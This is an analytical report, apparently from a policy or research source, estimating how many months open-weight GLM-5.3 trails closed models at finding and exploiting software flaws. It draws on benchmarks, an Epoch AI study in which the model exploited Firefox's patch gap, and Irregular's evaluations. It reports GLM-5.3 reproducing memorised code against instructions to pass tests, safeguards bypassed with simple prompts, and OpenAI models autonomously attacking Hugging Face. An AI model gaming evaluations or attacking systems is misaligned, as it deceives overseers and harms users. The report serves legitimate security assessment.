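Z.ai reported results on three cyber benchmarks in the model card. ExploitGym's figures are numbers of tasks solved, and the others are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
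| ExploitGym, two hours | 105 | 29 | 36 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 has the highest score on CyberGym, where a model must trigger a flaw that the testers describe to it. Its lead over Mythos 5 is about ten of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran the test only once. Chance could easily move a score by a point, so GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are effectively tied.

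A tie on CyberGym is weak evidence about the models' relative ability, because the benchmark is close to saturation. The six models in the table are within eight points of each other on CyberGym but spread over 54 points on ExploitBench. A recent version of DeepSeek V4-Pro also scored 83.3% on CyberGym, half a point behind Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3 is far behind the leaders on the two exploit-building tests. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which is 70% of Mythos 5's score, and in six hours it solved 53% as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos 5. The ExploitBench score is the average level of control GLM-5.3 gained over the targeted software, equal to 8.7 of the benchmark's 16 levels, not the share of flaws for which it built complete exploits.

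GLM-5.3 has nevertheless improved most at exploitation, as Z.ai points out in the model card. Its ExploitBench score is more than double GLM-5.2's, and it solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks in six hours, though GLM-5.2 had set a very low baseline.

### How far to trust them

Sources disagree about which Anthropic model one column of the table describes. The model card labels it "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", and Axios also compares GLM-5.3 with Fable 5, but KrASIA and eWeek attribute the same cyber scores to Mythos 5. "Fallback" presumably means that another model takes over when Fable's safeguards block a request. If the scores were produced that way, Mythos 5 without such safeguards might score higher, and GLM-5.3 would be further behind than the table suggests.

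Z.ai did not run all the tests itself, so the table combines results from different testers, who may have used different settings. Z.ai says it ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on ExploitGym. Its ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those from the joint British and American test to the decimal, so it probably took them from there.

Z.ai used 869 ExploitGym tasks, although the benchmark's paper describes 898. If the American models attempted all 898, they had 29 more chances to score. But even if GLM-5.3 had solved all 29, its six-hour total would have been 159, which is 88 fewer than Mythos 5's.

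Z.ai's time limits also complicate the comparison, because Z.ai adjusted them for how fast each model usually produces text. It assumed 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so in two hours GLM-5.3 could produce about 830,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 290,000. This is realistic, since an attacker in a hurry would care about speed, but it means the scores measure speed as well as skill. A fairer test of skill is to compare GLM-5.3 after two hours with Kimi K3 after six, when each would have had time for a little over 800,000 tokens. At those points, GLM-5.3 had solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 had solved 70. GLM-5.3 therefore still leads, but by less than when both models have two hours.

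GLM-5.3 also gained less from extra time. Four more hours raised its total by 24%, compared with 36% for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be partly because a fast model does most of what it can in the first two hours. It could also mean that GLM-5.3 makes less progress on problems that need sustained work, where AISI found GLM-5.2 weakest.

Z.ai had strong commercial reasons to publish good results. According to KrASIA, its share price rose by more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, helped by enthusiasm for GLM-5.2. eWeek quotes Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, as calling the company's commercial footing "completely unsustainable". The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive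 tools too. That argument gave Z.ai a reason to emphasise finding flaws, which defenders need most, over exploiting them.

Even so, Z.ai seems to have reported its ExploitBench score honestly, since the score lies between those that Japan's AI Safety Institute and CAISI later measured. Z.ai also published exploit-building results in which its model lost by a wide margin. It disclosed more about its methods than many developers do, including the software it ran the model in, the time limits and the steps it took against cheating.

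### Separate lags for finding and exploiting flaws

Converting these scores into months requires the date on which a closed model first did as well. On CyberGym, that date depends almost entirely on how close a score must be to count as a match. No closed model in Z.ai's table reached GLM-5.3's 84.5%, so if a closed model must score at least as high, GLM-5.3 had no lag. If a score within one point is enough, a closed model had matched it by 9 June, when Mythos 5 was released, so the lag to the release of GLM-5.3's weights is at least 2.6 months.

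Z.ai's table also leaves out GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that this model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. If CyberGym was one of them, a closed model may have matched GLM-5.3's score two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

The ExploitBench results are clearer because the scores are further apart. Z.ai's score, like the Japanese institute's, puts GLM-5.3 just below CAISI's result for Mythos Preview, the earliest closed model known to have scored higher. The lag in building exploits is therefore again 4.7 months measured to the release of the weights, or 6.3 months measured to 16 October.

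So Z.ai's results fit a lag of six to seven months in exploit-building, if the count ends in October, but not on CyberGym. One would expect this if the Cyber ECI still resembles its June version, in which most tests measured exploit-building.

The exploit-building lag was shorter for people without access to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5, the best closed model generally available in April, scored well below GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The next closed model to beat GLM-5.3's score was probably Mythos 5 or its public counterpart in June, so the public may have had a closed model this good at building exploits for less than three months before an open-weight one was available. That estimate depends on comparing Z.ai's score with CAISI's, but GLM-5.3 also scored higher in the Japanese institute's stricter test than GPT-5.5 did in CAISI's.

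The lag in finding flaws is less certain than the CyberGym result suggests. CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, which lets it skip most of the search, though Z.ai and much of the press call the benchmark a test of vulnerability discovery. GLM-5.3 could therefore match Mythos 5 on CyberGym and still be months behind at auditing unfamiliar code.

### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

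Fasano and colleagues likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits on their own. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AsiaOne doesn't specify which Mythos model was tested.

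These two rates are very close. An attacker would expect as many working attacks from seven attempts with GLM-5.3 as from six with Mythos. A tester would need roughly 2,200 attempts with each model to be reasonably confident that a two-percentage-point difference was not due to chance.

Under the ECI's formula, the difference between 12% and 14% corresponds to one or two points of capability on benchmarks with the slopes that Epoch AI uses as examples. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. Anthropic's result is more favourable to GLM-5.3, but the two estimates don't contradict each other, because the tests are different and the scores are uncertain.

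Two models with similarly low success rates can also differ more on particular kinds of flaw. Both can succeed 12% of the time by solving the same easy cases, while one gets much further on the hard ones. ExploitBench can detect this difference because it gives credit for partial progress, and GLM-5.3 was only slightly behind Mythos Preview there too.

Anthropic had reasons to report that GLM-5.3 was close. It had restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other developers to produce similar models soon, and a near-match within five months supports that decision. It also supports Anthropic's argument that GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues also tested, needed stronger ones. But a company that sells access to closed models gains little by announcing that a free one is almost as good.

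The choice of Mythos Preview reduces that tension, because Anthropic had already replaced it with Mythos 5 by late September. In Z.ai's table, Mythos 5 solved nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3. "Close to Mythos" means close to where the frontier was in April, though readers could take it to mean close to the current frontier.

Anthropic's result fits Epoch AI's estimate well, because a model one or two points weaker than Mythos Preview would have been about six and a half months behind on 16 October.

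AsiaOne reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind leading American systems. If CAISI counted between release dates, as it did for GLM-5.2, this puts GLM-5.3 level with the leading American systems of late April, within days of GPT-5.5's release. Anthropic and CAISI, despite their different interests, would then be matching GLM-5.3 to closed models from about the same time.

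### Irregular's multi-stage attacks

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out an entire attack. It used CyScenarioBench, its set of attack scenarios based on real incidents. In each scenario, a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model worked across several machines, repaired its tools when they broke, and refused none of the tasks.

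GLM-5.2 had completed none. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model often finished the early stages of an attack but could not build on them. Irregular placed it in a similar range overall to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable and worse at completing scenarios than all three closed models. It concluded that GLM-5.2's main weakness was keeping a long attack going, and that its individual techniques were about as sophisticated as those of the closed models.

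That agrees with AISI's results, in which GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on a simulated network than on short tasks. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios with the same base model as GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2's weakness came at least partly from its post-training.

GLM-5.3 was still well behind closed models. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the scenarios had been equally hard, but the two tests weren't identical, and GPT-6 Astra's may have been easier.

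Counting every scenario that a model completes at least once is generous, because one success in many attempts counts as much as success every time. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded in every attempt at its three scenarios, its average success rate would have been 23%, compared with Mythos 5's score of 36.7% in June. Unless Irregular had made the scenarios much harder since then, GLM-5.3 was clearly below Mythos 5.

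Irregular observed that closed models had gone through the same progression, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3's weights were released about eight and a half months after GPT-5.2, which gives one estimate of the lag. Counting to 16 October instead gives about ten months. Both figures are longer than Epoch AI's estimate, but they are probably upper limits, because GPT-5.2 was at the start of the progression and GLM-5.3 may have outperformed it.

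| Skill | Evidence | Lag to the release of GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering a flaw from a description | CyberGym | None, or at least 2.6 months if a near-tie counts |
| Building an exploit | ExploitBench | 4.7 months |
| Completing an attack in several stages | CyScenarioBench | Up to about 8.5 months |

The lag seems to grow with the length and difficulty of the task, but the bottom row is the least certain. Kimi K3's one complete run of AISI's "The Last Ones" implied a lag of less than four months for long attacks. That exercise is a narrower test than 13 scenarios because it uses one network with a fixed order of steps, but the two results show how much a lag based on first successes depends on the exercise.

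Irregular's business is testing AI models, so it has an interest in concluding that capable models need careful testing. It may also have closer ties to Z.ai's competitors than to Z.ai, since the developers of closed models supplied the CyScenarioBench scores in Epoch AI's June index. But it tested the officially released version of GLM-5.3, so other testers can examine the same model. It also reported a problem that could undermine its own evaluations.

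### Answers from memory

In a separate evaluation, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review of the transcripts, done with the help of an AI agent, found that memory had played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The model had seen the original code in training and could reproduce it, so it could find a planted flaw by looking for what had changed. That takes much less skill than recognizing a flaw in unfamiliar code.

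This broke no rules in that evaluation. In some runs memory supplied an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion GLM-5.3 had already reached, so the share of successes that depended on memory could be anywhere from a few per cent to 80%.

Irregular then ran tests in which it explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular considers this reward hacking, which means achieving the rewarded result by a method the test was supposed to rule out. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

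Suppose a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks through skill and remembers the answers to half of the rest, so it scores 85%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the higher score implies almost nine extra points of capability, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. The effect on a finished Cyber ECI would be smaller, because the index combines several benchmarks and gives little weight to scores near the top of the curve.

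Z.ai took steps to stop the model from cheating by looking up answers. For CyberGym, it removed the code's version history, which can reveal how programmers later repaired a flaw. In all three cyber tests, it took away the model's web tools and limited its internet access to essential sites, such as those that distribute software packages. These limits stop most such attempts, but some of the permitted sites also carry repaired versions of open-source programs, so the model may still be able to find some answers.

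These measures don't affect what a model has already memorized, and Pogorelec reports Irregular's warning that cutting off the internet does not solve the problem. CyberGym is particularly exposed because its flaws are old and public, so a model may have seen the repaired code in training. The automatic grader checks only for the right crash and would not detect this. Z.ai had another AI model check for cheating on some of its programming benchmarks, but it lists no such check for the cyber tests.

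Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation inflates scores on both sides of the comparison. It shortens the measured lag only if open-weight models benefit more. They might, because Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers train harder for benchmarks, but Irregular's results don't show whether they do.

This problem is most likely to have affected the CyberGym tie. It is somewhat less likely to have affected the exploit-building results, because a model that knows where a flaw lies must still build the exploit, although it could also have memorised a published one. Irregular's 13 scenarios are probably the least affected, since remembering source code helps little in finding a way through an unfamiliar network.

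## Evidence from real software and real attacks

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes software hard to attack in practice. ExploitBench removes the sandbox that would normally confine the browser component, nobody defends AISI's simulated network, and CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw to look for. In figures that noze takes from the CyberGym paper, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered 9.4% of the flaws when it had a description and 3.5% at the level with the least information. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can break into a product people use every day. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could break into such products.

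### Six releases of Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its source code before it ships them to users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla presents these fixes as ordinary improvements and doesn't describe the flaws. But anyone who recognises a security fix can work out what it repairs and attack people who don't have it yet. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines.

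On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had exploited the patch gap in six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Ament and colleagues summarise Lee's full report, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026).

The researchers gave the model a Firefox release, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day of the release. The model had to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The model got one instruction at the start and no further help, worked offline, and had up to 48 hours per attempt.

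GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases, which were the current versions of Firefox from 17 September to 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Mozilla released a new version about once a week, so an attacker who started on release day would have had roughly five or six days left before the next one.

The six out of six figure counts releases broken, and the success rate per attempt could be lower. The sample is also small. If each release were an independent trial, a model that could break only 61% of releases would have a one in twenty chance of breaking all six. The releases weren't really independent, because three were minor updates to the other three.

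The attacks on the most recent releases also relied on the same second flaw. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to find a way of controlling part of the browser, but Firefox's other defences kept it away from the visitor's files. It got past them with a flaw that nobody had published, and KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Epoch AI expects the fix to make such attacks considerably harder, so GLM-5.3 might do much worse on later releases.

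That second flaw is still the strongest part of the result, because GLM-5.3 had no description of it and no fix to learn from, and Mozilla's repair confirms that it was real.

The $1,000 covers the computing for one successful attack once everything was in place. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. The six attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. A criminal wouldn't need the offline environment but would need some trial and error, so a first attack would probably cost between $1,000 and $100,000.

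The model built the attacks without human input, as Bogaart and colleagues say, but people had first worked out how to set it to the task. Epoch AI meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but its staff probably had more skill and patience than such a hacker. However, anyone who repeats the attack now has the advantage of knowing that it is possible.

No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. This agrees with Fasano and colleagues, who used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The attacker in this scenario also wouldn't need to download the weights, since Z.ai's paid service would have worked.

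### The failure on Chrome

Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, but they failed. The failure is a useful check on the benchmarks, because ExploitBench's flaws all come from Chrome, and GLM-5.3 had reached the highest level of control with eight of them in the Japanese institute's test. It achieved nothing against the whole browser comparable to its results on Firefox.

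Success on ExploitBench carried over to one browser but not to Chrome, a difference no one could have predicted from the benchmark score alone. One possible reason is that a real attacker also has to escape Chrome's sandbox. Another is that ExploitBench points the model to flaws that exist in the version under test, whereas Epoch AI's model had to find its own among recent changes.

Ament and colleagues don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The attempt might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose early test results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

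### What closed models had done with Firefox

Closed models had worked on the same browser for months. The table puts their results beside GLM-5.3's.

| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Find new flaws in Firefox | 22 fixes in Firefox 148 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Find new flaws in Firefox | 271 fixes in Firefox 150 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Build exploits from 18 published fixes | 8 working exploits |
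| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Attack six releases, using fixes not yet shipped | 6 releases compromised |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Find new flaws in Firefox | 81 flaws |

The first two results come from Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, and the last from EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

The closest match to Epoch AI's study is Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. (An N-day exploit attacks a flaw that is already public.) Working alone from 18 recent Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview built exploits that ran its own code for eight of them. It did nearly as well on Windows without source code, building eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of the operating system. Each attack turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic's generally available models could also build exploits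 with their safeguards off, but fewer.

Anthropic's test, where Mythos Preview scored eight out of 18, was stricter in one respect than the test where GLM-5.3 scored six out of six. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview on every fix in the set, while GLM-5.3 could pick the fixes that looked most promising and needed only one route that worked. A model that can exploit just one fix in twenty would still have a 92% chance of finding at least one it can exploit among fifty.

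GLM-5.3 had the harder task in another respect, because it had to run code inside the browser's sandbox and then escape the sandbox. Code inside the sandbox can't normally read the user's files, so an exploit that runs code may be only the first half of an attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also separates the two steps. Some of the flaws AI had found were ways out of the sandbox, and the reports of those flaws assumed that the attacker had already taken over the process inside it.

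The two tests therefore show that Mythos Preview could turn published fixes into exploits before GLM-5.3 did, but not which model is better. When Anthropic reported the result, it described Mythos Preview as its most capable model, so it probably ran the test before Mythos 5 came out in June.

*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some flaws that more capable models found first. A closed model finds a flaw deep in the code, Mozilla publishes the fix, and the fix shows a weaker model where to look. The weaker model doesn't have to find the flaw itself, so the measured lag in finding flaws can overstate how long users are safe from them.

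There are also many more fixes to learn from. Since February, when Mozilla began using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to search for flaws, it has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025.

Mozilla had already started to shorten the patch gap before the study came out. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that its faster release cycle began in September, so GLM-5.3 succeeded against a browser that was already getting roughly weekly updates. Mozilla also keeps certain tests secret until a fix ships, because they can reveal how the flaw works. It plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times, so that no single batch reveals every part of an attack, but it has not said when it will start doing this.

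### Z.ai's list of new vulnerabilities

According to SC Magazine UK, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 it reported 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 projects, including operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities, or 45%, as critical or high in severity, although SC Magazine UK calls the same group "medium-to-high".

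If most of these findings are correct, GLM-5.3 is very good at finding flaws, the skill the Cyber ECI measures least well. But outsiders could check hardly any of these findings. noze reports that on 18 August Z.ai's public ledger gave details of only 53. The other 2,383, almost 98%, were under embargo.

An embargo is normal practice and gives a program's maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. It also means that anyone outside Z.ai and the affected projects could have confirmed at most 53 entries from the ledger at that point. A published entry doesn't by itself show that a maintainer agreed with it or fixed anything.

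The CyberGym paper gives an idea of how far raw totals can shrink when checked. It also used AI to search for new flaws, and noze reports that the search started with 759 crashes in programs that were supposed to be repaired. Only 35 still occurred in the latest versions, and these came down to nine distinct new flaws. Z.ai's ledger lists vulnerabilities instead of raw crashes, and GLM-5.3 is far better than the models in that paper, so the ledger's total should shrink much less, but it still needs checking.

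Anthropic keeps a similar list for closed models. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, after outside security firms helped check them. To its knowledge, the projects had fixed 629, or about 12%.

That low share reflects how busy maintainers are more than the quality of the reports. The small number of public entries shouldn't count against Z.ai, because its list was only days old when noze read it. GLM-5.3's list is about half as long as Claude's, but this doesn't show that it finds flaws half as well, since the two companies may have spent very different amounts on the search, looked at different programs and set different standards for what counts as a finding. A fair comparison would give both models the same code and budget, then count the flaws that maintainers accept.

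### Reported attacks and defences

Three groups of events in the second half of 2026 bear on what open-weight models do outside tests.

In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found attackers using "open-source AI agents" against Taiwan's government. Axios didn't name a model, and the phrase doesn't settle whether it was open-weight. An agent is the software that lets a model run commands and use tools, and either can be open without the other. The CyberGym paper, for example, ran GPT-4.1, a closed model, inside an open-source agent called OpenHands. Z.ai has done roughly the reverse, using Anthropic's Claude Code to run its own open-weight models on CyberGym.

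The Axios report doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight model, though they may well have. They can't have used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because Axios published the report on 14 August, two weeks before the weights were released.

In the second case, the defender definitely used an open-weight model. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that OpenAI models acting autonomously attacked Hugging Face in July, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, identifies the attacker as GPT-5.6 Sol.

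GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the best closed models at attacking networks. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier on every test the government institutes gave it, but it was still useful for containing the attack. Containment means working out what the intruder did and cutting off its access, and defenders have the help of their own staff and control of their own systems. The case is therefore weak evidence of how GLM-5.2 compares with GPT-5.6 Sol as an attacker, but it shows that a model can lag on an index made up mostly of offensive tests and still be good enough for real defensive work.

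In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. One incident can't settle the disagreement. Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually skilled staff, and most organisations would have struggled to stop the attack.

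The third case is the large number of serious flaws that became known in October. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists several, including PHP2Shell, HTTP2Shell and a flaw in the compression software Brotli. PHP2Shell affected PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. American authorities warned that attackers were already exploiting PHP2Shell and the Brotli flaw. Apple fixed nearly 300 flaws in macOS that month. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counts 52 fixes in Chrome, four of them for critical flaws, and 167 in Firefox 159.

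Security NEXT doesn't name any AI model in connection with PHP2Shell, HTTP2Shell or the Brotli flaw, so its reports are not evidence that an open-weight model found these flaws or took part in the attacks.

During Epoch AI's study, GLM-5.3 found one of the many flaws fixed in Firefox 159. This is the only documented contribution by an open-weight model to that month's browser fixes, but open-weight models may have found some of the other flaws without anyone reporting it.

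The totals are a poor guide to how much AI is finding, because they can rise when companies simply change how they report flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer point out that Mozilla used to group memory flaws found by its own staff into one entry and now lists each separately. Software companies also don't have to publish an entry for every flaw they find themselves.

### From single cases to a lag

A single success, as in the Firefox study, can prove that a capability exists. Measuring a lag also requires knowing when closed and open-weight models first had that capability, and the study gives only a latest possible date for open-weight models. GLM-5.3 had it when its weights were released on 28 August, but Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 might have succeeded earlier if given the same tools and 48 hours.

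The date for closed models is just as uncertain. Counting from Mythos Preview's release on 7 April gives a lag of 4.7 months, the same as for exploit-building on ExploitBench, but this assumes that Mythos Preview would have passed Epoch AI's test and that no earlier closed model would have. If GPT-5.4 could have passed in March, the lag is longer. Epoch AI could settle this by testing a series of older models on the same six releases, at about $1,000 a release if they cost as much to run as GLM-5.3.

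Real attacks are even harder to date. Criminals may take weeks to adopt a new model, victims may take months to notice an intrusion, and investigators may publish later still or not at all. Together, these delays can easily exceed the lag between open and closed models. Attackers also choose their tools for price and convenience, so a model may have been capable of an attack before the first known case of its use in one.

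For similar reasons, a small number of known attacks using open-weight models doesn't show that these models are weak. Suppose criminals use an open-weight model in 5% of attacks, and investigators identify the model in 2% of those. Out of 1,000 attacks, 50 would involve an open-weight model, but investigators would know of only one.

The known cases also probably over-represent closed models, because a closed model's developer may notice misuse and report it. If an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server, the only evidence is the attack itself, which might look the same if a person or another model had carried it out.

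Attackers may also have little need for AI-built exploits yet. Anthropic notes that a real campaign also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, and a model that makes one of these steps easier doesn't remove the others. Epoch AI's newsletter of 8 October links to data that, according to its web address, shows cyber incidents have been flat since the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. On that date, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for less than six weeks.

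## What a lag of months gives defenders

When a closed model becomes good at hacking, its developer can still choose who uses it. Defenders who get early access can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. By the time an open-weight model that anyone can run unobserved is as good, they will have fixed many of the flaws it might have exploited. AISI therefore describes the lag as preparation time, and judged in July that defenders had only a short window.

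This reasoning depends on three assumptions, each only partly true: that defenders get early access, that their fixes reach users before the open-weight model is released, and that attackers can't do the same damage with closed models in the meantime.

### Who had early access

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders such a head start. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations whose software many others depend on. After a month, most had each found hundreds of serious flaws (those rated high or critical), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

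Fifty organisations is a small part of the software industry. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the programme later added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic was still planning an expansion on 22 May, so these organisations had at most a little over three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

Everyone else had to use models on general sale. GPT-5.5 was available from late April, and in June Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Techdirt reports that within days the US government put export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access. On 23 June, eleven days later, the administration was still debating how to release them. A hospital or a small software firm therefore had access to a model of this class for less than two and a half months before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

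It isn't clear how much the outsiders lost. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier calls the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in building exploits, which defenders often don't need to do. If Schneier is right, ordinary defenders lost fairly little from the restriction, but it also kept less from attackers than Anthropic hoped.

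### Whether fixes arrive in time

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those by hand and found 91% were real and 62% serious.

Then the work slowed down. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. It still had another 827 confirmed flaws to report. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports so they had time to write fixes.

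Schneier found it suspicious that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws and that Anthropic had published so little detail. An innocent explanation for both is the convention that whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days or, if a fix comes sooner, until about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to update. In May, most of the 90 days had yet to pass.

That explanation has since become weaker. Anthropic's public tally, which includes less serious flaws, stood at 1,596 reported and 97 fixed on 22 May. By 2 November it was 5,087 reported and 629 fixed. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and the projects fixed about three, so the backlog of unfixed flaws rose from roughly 1,500 to almost 4,500. Anthropic says it misses some fixes that projects don't announce, but the backlog still grew unless it missed more than four in five of the fixes made in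 that period.

Companies repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

The Cloud Security Alliance compares the 97 fixes in open-source projects with the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found, and concludes that less than 1% had been repaired. But the two figures cover different sets of software, so the comparison doesn't show how many flaws the partners fixed in their own products.

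A finished fix still has to reach users. Until it does, it can even help an attacker, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox.

### Seven months or four and a half

Defenders' time to find flaws is the lag minus the time it takes to write a fix and get it to users. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Users conventionally get another 45 days to update, which brings the total to 59 days. If a maintainer takes the full 90 days to write the patch, the total is 135 days.

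The timeline below starts on 7 April, when Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview. It shows the last day they could find a flaw and still have users protected before a comparable open-weight model arrived.

| | Window of 4.5 months | Window of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Window opens | 7 April | 7 April |
| Last day to find a flaw that takes 90 days to fix | 9 April | 25 June |
| Last day to find a flaw that takes two weeks to fix | 24 June | 9 September |
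| Window closes | 22 August | 7 November |

With quick fixes, the shorter window leaves eleven weeks and the longer one leaves twenty-two, both useful amounts of time. With slow fixes, the longer window still leaves eleven weeks, but the shorter one leaves only two days. Cutting the lag by about a third can therefore remove nearly all of its value to a slow-moving project.

The two-week average probably understates how long open-source projects take to fix flaws, because it includes only fixed flaws and most were still unfixed. Volunteer projects are likely to be closer to the 90-day row, and companies repairing their own products closer to the two-week row.

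Defenders should plan on a lag of 4.7 months, the time between the release of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The seven-month figure is measured back from October, when anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for seven weeks. It would be the better figure only if attackers took until November to start using the model, which is possible but not something to rely on.

Defenders get a new head start each time a closed model advances. No open-weight model had matched GPT-6 Astra on the Cyber ECI by October, so defenders still had time to look for flaws that only a model of that strength can find. But they start each new search with a backlog of unfixed flaws from the previous one.

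### Attackers who don't wait

Criminals and spies were using closed models well before GLM-5.3. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites Anthropic's reports of hackers using Claude, including what Anthropic called the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI, mostly closed models.

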